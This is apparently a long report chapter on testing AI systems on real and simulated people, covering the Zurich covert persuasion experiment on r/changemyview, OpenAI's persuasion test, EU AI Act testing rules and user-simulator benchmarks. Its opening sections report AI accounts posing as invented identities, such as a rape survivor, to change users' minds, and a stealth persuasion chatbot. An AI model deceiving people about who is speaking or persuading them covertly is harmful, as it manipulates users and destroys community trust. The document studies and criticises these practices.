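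Others disagreed about the risks. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab argued that it had harmed the forum itself, because members could no longer trust that they were arguing with people. A review limited to the risks to each participant can easily miss this kind of harm, because someone who read one AI comment may have lost very little.

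In late April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. The researchers then decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it intended to review such projects more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before researchers experimented on them. The university announced an investigation.

### What the Zurich experiment could show

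According to the researchers' draft, the personalised comments persuaded people 18% of the time and the generic ones 17%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. These percentages must measure something other than deltas per comment, such as deltas per discussion, because 137 deltas for 1,783 comments is less than 8%.

The strength of the design was its realism, because the posters held the opinions they defended, did not know they were in a study, and decided for themselves whether to award a delta. But posters award deltas publicly, in a forum that encourages them to do so, and a delta does not show what the poster believed a week later. The human commenters also chose which discussions to join, so the comparison with them was not randomised.

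The false identities make the result harder to interpret. If a comment by an invented rape survivor earned a delta, the poster may have been responding to the argument or to the testimony. An honest human commenter could not have used the same testimony. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of an AI system's skill at arguing from the effect of its false claims about who is speaking. The experiment also gives little support to the idea that personal data makes AI more persuasive, since the personalised comments did only one percentage point better than the generic ones.

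### OpenAI's test on a copy of the same forum

OpenAI also used r/changemyview to measure how persuasive its models were, but it worked from a downloaded copy. Its *o3-mini System Card* (2025), a report on one model's abilities and risks, describes the method. OpenAI took posts from the forum, along with persuasive replies that people had written, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators then rated how persuasive the replies were. A reply from one of the better models had about an 80 to 90% chance of being rated more persuasive than a human one.

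OpenAI could use this test to compare many models on the same posts and could repeat it for each new model. OpenAI deceived nobody on the forum, and the raters knew they were rating arguments. The moderators cited the test as evidence that the Zurich researchers could have studied persuasion without experimenting on people who had not consented.

But the person who posted the opinion never saw the AI's reply, so the test could not show whether it would have changed their mind. Raters may find an argument persuasive without ever having held the view it opposes. The record also contains no follow-up, in which the poster might have raised an objection that the model could not answer. And because OpenAI has an agreement to train on Reddit content, its models may already have been trained on some of the discussions.

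The Zurich draft put the personalised AI in the 99th percentile of human users, ranked by how often it won deltas, while OpenAI's figure is the chance that a rater prefers the AI's reply. Because these are different measures, we can't use the difference between them to judge whether persuasion works better on live users or on raters.

Using recorded posts does not settle the question of consent either. The people who wrote them had not agreed to help test a persuasive AI. Matthias Kettemann argues that public access to what people write has never meant consent to every use of it. He makes this point in *Klopft ein KI-Agent an die Tür*, a comment on an AI agent that joined an internet researchers' mailing list after the list's operators had refused it. Still, the possible harm is much smaller when nobody tries to change the writers' minds. The moderators also distinguished between using posts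 and experimenting on the people who wrote them, and said they were happy to provide data to researchers who asked first.

Later experiments measured persuasion more directly than either design. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. In one study, the AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for a charity.

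A chatbot that persuades people covertly may have a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), 3,160 participants used a chatbot for eight weeks or were in one of two comparison groups. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. Unlike the Zurich study, Kalla measured attitudes and included a randomised comparison with an ordinary chatbot. The people on r/changemyview had asked for counterarguments, though, so small effects on people who had not asked do not contradict the Zurich figures.

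### The EU's rules on testing in real-world conditions

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU's AI Act require consent for some product tests of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including tests that companies fund themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended these rules in July 2026 and added Article 60a. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* (2026), the extended testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

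The Act generally does not apply to research and development before a product reaches the market, but it does apply to tests in real-world conditions. Future of Life Institute's *Article 60* defines these as temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Tests on simulated users fall outside this definition, so they also save a developer legal work.

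Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated version of the Act, gives the conditions in full. Before a test, the developer must tell people what it is for, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause and how they can have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. The developer must then get their freely given consent, date and document it, and give them a copy. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can ask the developer to delete their personal data immediately and permanently.

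Qualified people must oversee the test. The developer must protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. It must also report serious incidents and, if it cannot reduce the danger at once, suspend or end the test. The national authority that supervises the market can inspect without warning, and the developer is liable for any damage under ordinary liability law.

The amendments extended Article 60 to more products and created a separate arrangement for others:

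| | Article 60 | Article 60a |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | High-risk uses in areas such as education and employment; now also AI in products such as medical devices and toys | AI in products such as cars, trains and aircraft |
| Where tests can take place | Anywhere in the EU, if the developer meets the conditions | Only in member states that choose to allow them and adopt a framework |
| Testing plan | The authority approves it; 30 days without an answer counts as approval, if national law allows this | The developer and the authority must agree on it |
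| Time limit | Six months, with a possible extension of six more | The same |
| Consent and withdrawal | Required, with an exception for law enforcement | The same |
| Reversible decisions | Required | Not among the conditions that every framework must include |

The last difference makes sense for vehicles, because nobody can undo a car's braking. But consent rules are harder to apply on a road. The Act defines the subject of a test as a person who participates in it, and it is unclear whether this includes a pedestrian who happens to cross in front of the car.

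Tacit approval under Article 60 is a weaker safeguard than the American requirement that a board approve a study before it begins. The EU's rules on consent are stricter, however. An American board can waive consent if requiring it would make the study impracticable, but Article 60 makes an exception only for law enforcement. Even under that exception, the test must have no negative effect on the people involved, and the developer must delete their data afterwards.

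A new AI tutor could easily fall under these rules, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate what pupils have learned and use the results to steer their lessons. Its developer could test it in a school for six months with consent. Training it live would be harder, because the developer must submit a test plan in advance and the tutor's policy would keep changing after the authority had approved the plan.

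Most chatbots are not high-risk systems, so Articles 60 and 61 do not apply to them. Article 60 also does not cover tests on products already on the market, where companies run most of their A/B tests. The articles would probably not have covered the Zurich accounts either, because arguing on a forum is not in itself a high-risk use and the Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. The amendments leave both gaps in place.

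### The case against treating experiments as the greater danger

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, has argued that people worry too much about experiments and too little about the untested decisions that experiments could replace. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she applied this argument to Facebook, which was already choosing which posts people saw. Nobody knew how those choices affected them, and an experiment could at least measure the effect.

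In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues tested how people judge these experiments, in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wanted to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that he would print the precautions on every doctor's badge, and others that he would put up posters. A third group read that he would randomly assign patients to one method or the other and see which saved more lives. Participants often rated the experiment as less appropriate than using either method for everyone.

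The researchers found the same pattern in other fields, including the design of self-driving cars, and among people with more education and scientific knowledge. Some participants thought an experiment needed consent but a general policy did not. Others thought experts should already know what works. Neither belief explained the whole effect.

The practical argument for testing is that it exposes fewer people to harm. Suppose a new version of a chatbot harms one user in 1,000. If a company tests it on 10,000 people, it harms about ten of them. If the company releases it to a million people without a test, it harms about 1,000, and without a comparison group the company may never learn that the new version was the cause. OpenAI's GPT-4o update reached only a small group in an A/B test before it launched to everyone.

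In *The minimum mean paradox* (2019), Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied that the survey result could come from the way the researchers had averaged the ratings. They point out that people may judge an experiment by whichever of its policies they like less. Suppose Anna rates badges 5 out of 5 and posters 3, while Ben rates badges 3 and posters 5. Each policy averages 4. If Anna and Ben each give the experiment the same rating as the policy they like less, it averages 3. The experiment then looks less popular than either policy, even though neither person rates it below the policy they like less.

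Their own studies of corporate experiments, in *Critical Condition* (2020), support this explanation. When people accepted all the policies in an experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception or lacked consent. They objected somewhat less to an experiment that included a policy they opposed than to the policy itself.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues, from Meyer's group, responded in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (2020) by asking each of 1,955 participants to judge both policies and the experiment, which removes the problem with averages. Many people still disapproved of an experiment although they approved of both policies. But Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis tried other scenarios in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (2023) and did not find a general aversion. The effect seems to be real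 in some cases, but it does not reliably predict how people will judge any particular experiment.

Meyer's argument is strongest when the company could properly give either option to everyone. The Zurich experiment does not meet that condition. Few people would accept a policy of filling a forum with invented rape survivors, so they could object to the experiment without having any special aversion to experiments. Live training also differs from the hospital director's choice between a badge and a poster, because developers can't inspect policies the agent hasn't learned yet.

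## How simulated people are built

Testing a system on simulated people doesn't require anyone's consent, but developers have to build the simulations first. Like an agent, a simulated user needs a policy. Developers can write the policy by hand, fit it to records of what people did, prompt a language model to play the user, or train a language model specifically to behave like one.

### Rules written by hand

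Researchers who built spoken dialogue systems in the 2000s needed about 10,000 conversations to train one with reinforcement learning. A recorded collection typically held about 1,000, and it was hard to record more without a working system. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007), Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues avoided this problem by using a simulated user that needed no data.

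This simulated user has a goal and an agenda. The goal consists of constraints, such as a central bar that serves beer, and requests, such as the bar's name, address and phone number. The agenda is a stack of things to say. At the start, the program picks a random goal, turns each constraint into a statement and each request into a question, and puts a goodbye at the bottom. On every turn, it takes one or more items off the top.

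In the researchers' example, the user asks for a bar that serves beer. The system takes this to mean a wine bar and asks about the price range. The program puts two items on top of the stack, first the answer "cheap" and then a correction about the beer. The correction comes off first, so the user doesn't give the price until the next turn. When the system checks that it should look for beer, the user confirms this and adds that the bar should be cheap and central. The system then suggests Murphy's on Main Square. Since this gives the name and address, the program deletes those questions, and the user asks only for the phone number before saying goodbye.

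The program outputs coded acts, such as inform(pricerange = cheap), so a system trained on them learns nothing about how people phrase things. The program chooses some details at random, such as how many items the simulated user takes off the stack at once, using probabilities that the researchers set by hand.

Researchers trained a dialogue system on about 60,000 simulated conversations, with a reward of 20 points for success minus 1 for every turn. The average reward levelled off at about 14 points, the reward for succeeding in six turns. They then asked 40 people to use the system for tasks such as finding a cheap Chinese restaurant. It recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations, even though its speech recogniser got about 30% of the words wrong.

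This was a good result for a simulated user built without data. It probably helped that the researchers had given the 40 people goals too. The simulation includes callers who do not know what they want, or who lose patience halfway through, only if a designer writes a rule for them.

### Road users fitted to recordings

Developers of driverless cars have plenty of recordings from which to build simulated people. They can fit a model to copy the recorded actions, a method called *behaviour cloning*. Researchers have also used it to make partners for cooperative games such as Overcooked.

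*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition for simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. An entrant's program receives a map, the traffic lights and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement. It simulates up to 128 road users for the next eight seconds, updating each one's position and direction ten times a second. The organisers score the program by how probable the real recording is, given its simulations.

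These simulated people are moving boxes, so they can't wave a pedestrian across the road. The competition also leaves out anyone who comes into view after the simulation starts.

A simpler way to use a recording is to replay it around the car under test. This works as long as the test car does what the original car did. Suppose the original car merged behind a van, and the test car merges in front of it. A real van driver would brake, but the replayed van keeps to its recorded path and hits the car, so the test counts a crash that a real driver would have prevented. Replay can also hide a danger. If the recorded driver slowed down to let the original car in, the replayed one slows down for the test car too, even if it cuts in so late that a real driver would have had no time to react. Traffic that reacts gives a stronger test because the car's actions affect what happens next.

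Montali and colleagues note that replayed drivers look much too aggressive because they never give way, while drivers that follow simple hand-written rules are too accommodating. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested replay on 2,636 scenes in which the tested car departs from its recorded path in a way that other drivers could reasonably handle. With replayed traffic, the car was in a collision in 83% of the scenes. The researchers chose scenes that would cause conflict, so replay would fail less often in ordinary traffic.

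They also criticise the Waymo competition because an entrant's program controls both the driverless car and the traffic around it, so it can coordinate them all and never has to react to a movement it did not plan. In *ReactSim-Bench*, the car follows a path that the simulator does not control. This is harder for models fitted to records, because the scene resembles their data less as the car moves further from its recorded path. Researchers call this mismatch *distribution shift*.

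Some researchers still prefer replay for testing. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reacting traffic to train a driving model but replayed traffic to test it. If the traffic reacted during the test, a bad score could come from either the driving model or the simulated drivers. Replay also gives every model the same test. These are good reasons to use replay for comparing models, but weaker ones when the aim is to learn how a car would do among real drivers. *nuPlan-R* (2025) instead replaced the rule-following traffic in an established driving benchmark with learned models that react.

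### A language model told to play a customer

A tester can create a simulated person by giving a language model a paragraph of instructions. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, used this method to test such agents.

In the online shop version, the agent can look up and change a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and has a document of rules to follow. GPT-4 plays the customer, using a short instruction that describes who the customer is, what they want and how they behave. The agent never sees this instruction, and the customer sees the agent's messages but not what it does in the database. At the end, a program checks whether the database is exactly as it should be and whether the agent gave the customer any information the task required. Nobody has to judge the conversation, but the researchers had to write each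 instruction so that only one outcome was correct.

In one task, the customer is Yusuf Rossi, who has received an order and wants to exchange two items for a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. If there is no full-size clicky keyboard with multicoloured lighting, he will take one with no lighting. In the instruction, he is also detail-oriented and wants to get everything done in one go.

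The customer first asks about "a couple of exchanges", and the agent asks for his email address. He would rather not share it and gives his name and postcode instead. The agent finds his account and asks which items he wants to exchange. He describes only the keyboard. The agent checks the stock and offers two full-size keyboards with clicky switches, one with white lighting and one with none, and he picks the one with none. The agent lists the details, asks him to confirm, and makes the exchange once he does.

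The customer mentions the thermostat only then. The agent finds the right one and the customer confirms again, but the shop's system rejects the exchange because it allows only one per order. The agent transfers him to a human, and the task counts as a failure.

Yao and colleagues blame the agent for this, since the rules told it to collect every item before making an exchange. They add that real customers don't know a shop's rules either. But the simulated customer also behaved oddly. It was supposed to want everything done at once, yet it agreed to exchange only the keyboard. Its instruction contained no email address, so it cited privacy concerns instead of giving one. In another conversation, the model made up an email address, which the shop's system could not find. A language model fills in whatever the description leaves out, and testers have little control over what it adds.

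A simulated customer can repeat the same request any number of times without remembering earlier conversations, which a real customer could not do. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o, the best agent, completed 61% of the shop's tasks on average, but it completed fewer than a quarter of them in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 2% of them in all eight, so it was reliable on some tasks and very poor at others.

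*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave the simulated customer less room to improvise. The customer has a faulty phone, and can check its signal or turn off airplane mode when the agent asks. Ordinary code simulates the phone, so the language model does not have to generate what is on the screen. The simulated customer's error rate was 16%, compared with 40% in the original shop tasks. Fewer errors make the customer more reliable, but not necessarily more like a person. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added simulated callers with accents and adjustable patience, who call from a noisy coffee shop and interrupt the agent.

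### Why a helpful assistant makes an odd user

The language models in these tests were mostly trained to be assistants, so they tend to write complete, tidy and accommodating messages. Most users reveal what they want bit by bit, make typos, and leave without a word when they have what they need.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an assistant drops these habits when it plays a user. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question in about 61% of cases, as an assistant would. The researchers compared it with UserLM-8b, a much smaller model they had trained to act as a user.

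| | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM-8b | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Likelihood that a person wrote the messages, according to an AI detector | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Stays in the user's role when asked for the answer | 39% | 94% | – |
| Keeps to its request when the assistant suggests something else | 71% | 95% | – |
| Ends the conversation where the real user did (F1 score, out of 100) | 1 | 64 | – |

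Models that are better assistants do not always simulate users better. The smaller GPT-4o mini stayed in the user's role 80% of the time, twice as often as GPT-4o. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) report a preliminary experiment with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, in which the version without assistant training behaved more like real users on writing tasks than the finished assistant did.

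### Models trained to act as users

Naous and colleagues trained a model called UserLM to write the person's side of a conversation, rather than the chatbot's side as an assistant does. They used 343,951 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. They started from a version of Llama 3 that had not been trained as an assistant, which worked better than starting from one that had.

GPT-4o first summarised what each person was trying to do. The researchers then trained the simulated user to write the person's opening message from this summary, to write each later message from the summary and the conversation so far, and to produce an end marker after the chatbot's last reply. They deliberately kept the summaries vague, because testers need a goal to steer the simulated user towards a task, but if the goal includes every detail, the simulated user just repeats it.

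When UserLM played the user in mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o solved 57% of them, compared with 75% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. That is plausible, but an unrealistic user can also make a task harder. UserLM often added demands that were not part of the task, such as a particular name for a function, and the researchers had to add guardrails to keep it on track. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scored simulated users on how closely they resembled real people in the customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*. UserLM scored 62 out of 100, while the best prompted model scored 76.

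UserLM learned by copying, but *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model called DITTO. DITTO writes a reply in the role of, say, a customer or a character from a novel. A language model judge scores the reply and writes a critique, which might point out that the character gave away a secret. DITTO then receives the critique and writes a second reply.

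Training compares all the first and second replies to the same prompt. Each reply gets a weight of

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is its score, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores in the group. If the average is 0.6, training makes a second reply that scored 0.8 more likely and a first reply that scored 0.4 less likely. Over time, the model learns to write the better version straight away, without a critique.

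DITTO is a small model, but it beat GPT-5.4 on six of ten tests, including both tests of simulating users. It did less well on a test of reproducing pupils' mistakes in mathematics, scoring 0.56, against 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.58 for the same small model trained on scores alone. On open-ended tasks, DITTO also depends on how well its judge recognises realistic behaviour. If the judge rates overly polite replies as realistic, DITTO will become too polite.

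### Profiles drawn from real conversations

UserLM imitates users in general, but a tester may want a range of people. Testers can describe characters in the prompt, such as an angry customer. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models overact these parts, sometimes adding stage directions such as sniffling. The same description also produces very different behaviour in different models, so testers who use different models to play the customer can't compare their results.

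Zhu and colleagues therefore took their characters from real people. GPT-4o read the WildChat conversations of 7,275 users and wrote a profile of each, with up to 15 instructions on how to write like them. Most instructions came with examples from the person's own messages. One instruction is to repeat words for emphasis, and its example, "the most the most famous food", shows how far to take the habit. The profiles also include details such as age and education. GPT-4o extracted those that the person had mentioned, and a separate process predicted the rest from cues in the conversations. *Know You First and Be You Better* had inferred profiles from real people's conversations with chatbots before *RealUserSim* did.

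One real user, a student, asked "can u list three things that the government does". Without a profile, the simulated student began with "Hi there!" and politely explained what it was looking for. With a profile, it wrote "hey can u tell me 3 things the government does". Across 600 conversations, a language model judged simulated and real users to match 24% of the time without profiles and 45% of the time with them.

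The researchers also gave these profiles to the customers in *τ-bench*. The agent's success rate fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points in the airline tasks and 3.5 in the shop tasks. The change ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3, depending on which model played the customer.

A profile of this kind describes how a person writes but not what they know. It also averages over all their conversations, so the simulated version of someone who mostly asked for homework help will sound much the same in an emergency. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) points out that *RealUserSim* can only draw on people who appear in the collection.

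A simulated user fitted to conversations with well-behaved chatbots may also react unrealistically to a badly behaved one, which is the case that matters in a safety test. Google Research's *ConvApparel* includes a check for this. The researchers recorded people talking to a good agent and a bad one, trained a simulator only on the conversations with the good one, and then had it talk to the bad one. Real people became more frustrated with the bad agent, so a realistic simulated user should too.

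### Simulated patients

The case for simulated people is especially strong in mental health, because it would be wrong to try an untested chatbot on people in crisis. Williams and colleagues simulated the users of their therapy chatbot, so they could watch it become harmful without hurting a patient.

The quality of a test like this depends on its simulated patients, which are the focus of *SimAI* (2026). The researchers used GPT-5 to shorten 45 patient profiles to two to five sentences each, because developers often know little about their real users. Four simulators then played each patient repeatedly in conversations with a version of GPT-4o that had extra training as a therapist. The therapist covered the same clinical topics in the same order each time so that the conversations were comparable, but it adapted its follow-up questions to the answers, which left the patients room to differ.

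The researchers assessed how well the simulated patients fitted their profiles and how much they varied. In a safety test, a patient who contradicts the profile doesn't show how the chatbot treats the kind of person the tester chose. Variation matters too, because two people with the same short description might behave quite differently. One might talk openly about suicidal thoughts while the other only hints at them. If the description always produces the same patient, a hundred conversations will test the chatbot on only one person.

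*SimAI* compares the patients, not the therapist, so it gives no evidence that a chatbot is safe. With good simulated patients, developers would need only computing time to run the 30,000 conversations it takes to show that a harm is rarer than 1 in 10,000. But the result would apply to real patients only if the simulator produced the kinds of people whom the chatbot harms, about as often as they occur in real life.

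## How closely simulated people match real ones

A simulator's *fidelity* is how closely it behaves like the people it stands for. Developers have to judge fidelity by what they need from the simulator, because a simulated customer can write like a real person and still accept work that a real person would reject, or sound like a polite machine and still prefer the same agents as real customers do.

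Simulated users can match real ones in three ways that are easy to confuse. A simulated user *sounds human* if readers can't tell its messages from a person's. A group of simulated users *matches the spread of human behaviour* if it has impatient, confused and talkative members in about the same proportions as the real group. Simulated users *rank agents as people would* if the agents that do best with them also do best with people. Researchers call the difference between results in simulation and results with real people the *sim-to-real gap*, a term from robotics.

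### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues measured this gap by replacing the simulated customers in *τ-bench* with people. They kept the tasks, the agent (GPT-5.2) and the scoring program the same. 451 adults in the United States played the customers in 165 shop and airline tasks, with three people for each task. Each person read the customer's instructions, chatted with the agent and filled in a survey about it. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers.

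They then scored each model on the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four scores compare behaviour, one compares how often the agent succeeds, and one compares the survey answers.

| Part of the index | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Information | How much detail users give, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
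| Clarification | Doubt, certainty and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Task outcomes | The agent's success on easy and hard tasks | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| **Index** | Average of the six | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** |

The behaviour scores use the Dice coefficient. If people show a trait at rate H and the simulator shows it at rate M, the score is

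100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

If people are polite in 40% of their messages and the simulator in 10%, the score is 100 × 2 × 10 / 50 = 40. The score would be the same if the two rates were swapped. Because the formula depends on the ratio of the rates, rare traits count as much as common ones. In one of the researchers' tests, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of messages and the simulator never did, which gives a score of 0 for a difference that would hardly affect an agent.

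For task outcomes, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and found the difference between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator at each level. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to levels with more tasks, and subtracted the average from 100. If the agent succeeded 12 percentage points more often with the simulator at every level, the score would be 88. The ratings score is 100 minus the average difference between the simulator's survey answers and people's, as a percentage of the scale.

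DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, at 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the three groups of participants with one another, so 92.7 is a more realistic target than 100. About two-thirds of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people comes from communication style and ratings. On task outcomes, it matched people almost as closely as the groups of people matched one another.

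### How simulated customers make the task easier

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The person in the study typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. The simulated customer finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

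Other conversations had the same pattern. People kept 29% of their messages to three words or fewer, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used polite words such as "please" or "sorry" in 49% of its messages, and people used them in 15% of theirs. When the agent looked up the wrong flight booking, one person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice and gave no further help, while GPT-4o apologised and offered the agent something else to do.

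The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It did worse with the four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because those models are bad at following complicated instructions.

An agent can succeed at a task even when the simulated customer breaks its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checked tasks from the *τ-bench* family and found that the customer had done so in nearly a quarter of the successful conversations.

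Success here means passing *τ-bench*'s check of the final database. The people in the study considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. Customers can't see the database, so they may miss a mistake, but the check also rejects good solutions that the task's author did not foresee.

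### Inflated ratings and the weak link to capability

Some developers also ask simulated users how satisfied they are. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.1 answer the survey about the same conversations that people had rated. On a three-point scale for how human-like the agent was, GPT-5.1's score was 1.11 points higher than people's. Its overall rating was higher by 18% of the scale, and it also gave a higher score for willingness to use the agent again. It scored the agent slightly lower than people did only on whether the agent had completed the task.

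More capable models do not reliably simulate customers better. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 on the index and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the smaller and older GPT-4o mini (72.1) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (74.7). The exception was OpenAI's GPT models, which generally improved with capability, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1.

The researchers also tried to fix the problem with better instructions. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, ask questions, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The share containing dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The researchers tested only one prompt on one model, so a different prompt might work better, but the result shows that correcting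 some habits can make others worse.

The human data has weaknesses too. The participants were playing a part and had no air purifier to return, so real customers may be even less patient. The researchers also had GPT-5 check how well people had played their parts, and kept only the conversations that passed. This removed careless participants, but may also have removed some untidy behaviour that simulators lack. The behaviour scores mostly rely on lists of words and phrases. The score for reactions to errors counts angry words anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

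### Some groups of people are harder to simulate

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked whether simulated customers represent some groups better than others. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent for all 115 shop tasks in *τ-bench* and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who didn't know the customer had changed could easily conclude that the agent had improved.

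The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of these tasks. They had ranked the tasks' difficulty by how many times the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, from zero to five, and chosen three tasks from each of the six levels, so its average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With Americans it was 45.2%, which looks like a small error.

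But that average combines larger errors that partly cancel out. The agent succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated attempts. Across all six levels of simulated performance, from zero to five successes, the average difference was 15.1 percentage points. Chance explains part of the result for the hardest tasks, since an agent can fail five times in a row on a task that is merely difficult. It is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%.

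The size of the error also depended on who the customers were:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average difference from simulation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

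The difference in success rates between the two American groups remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. A developer who tested the agent only on simulated customers would not have found that it served one group of Americans much worse than another.

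Simulation can also mislead developers about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible for each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures in simulation but only 24% of those with people, who more often misunderstood the task or left out part of it. A developer who relies on simulated customers might therefore work on how well the agent carries out clear requests and overlook its need to notice incomplete ones.

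### The spread of behaviour in coding and writing

Mehri and colleagues compared 24 simulators with real ChatGPT users who wanted help with coding or writing, using 5,000 real conversations for each. They gave each simulator the real users' goals and had it pursue those goals in conversation with another chatbot.

A language model then described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and compared the share of real and simulated conversations in each. Their measure of the difference is 0 if the shares are identical. Two sets of real users with similar goals scored 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored about 0.25 for coding and 0.47 for writing, so both behaved very differently from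 real users, especially in writing.

To check the clusters, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster. The participants picked the odd one out 87% of the time.

A simulator can fail this test by leaving out things that real users do or by adding things they rarely do. Gemini 3.1 Pro did both when it played people who wanted help with code. It was good at rejecting solutions and asking for alternatives, but it seldom gave the short, businesslike orders that many real users give, and it used greetings and thanks too often.

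These results don't agree well with the User-Sim Index. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best simulators here but did poorly in customer service. The contrast is even greater for HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to simulate people. It came last of 31 in customer service, with an index of 46.9, but nearly matched the best models in coding. The two studies also measured different things, so it is hard to say how much of the contrast comes from the tasks. A simulator's good score in one setting is little evidence that it will do well in another.

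Mixing simulators helped slightly. When the researchers chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the coding score improved from 0.246 to 0.226. Mixing works only if the simulators differ, and many of the 24 simulators were very similar.

### Telling simulated shoppers from real ones

In Google Research's *ConvApparel*, 897 paid participants shopped for clothes in 4,146 conversations with the good and bad agents, without knowing that there were two. The researchers compared the participants with three simulated shoppers. One had only written instructions, one also saw similar real conversations before each message, and one was a model they had trained on the real conversations.

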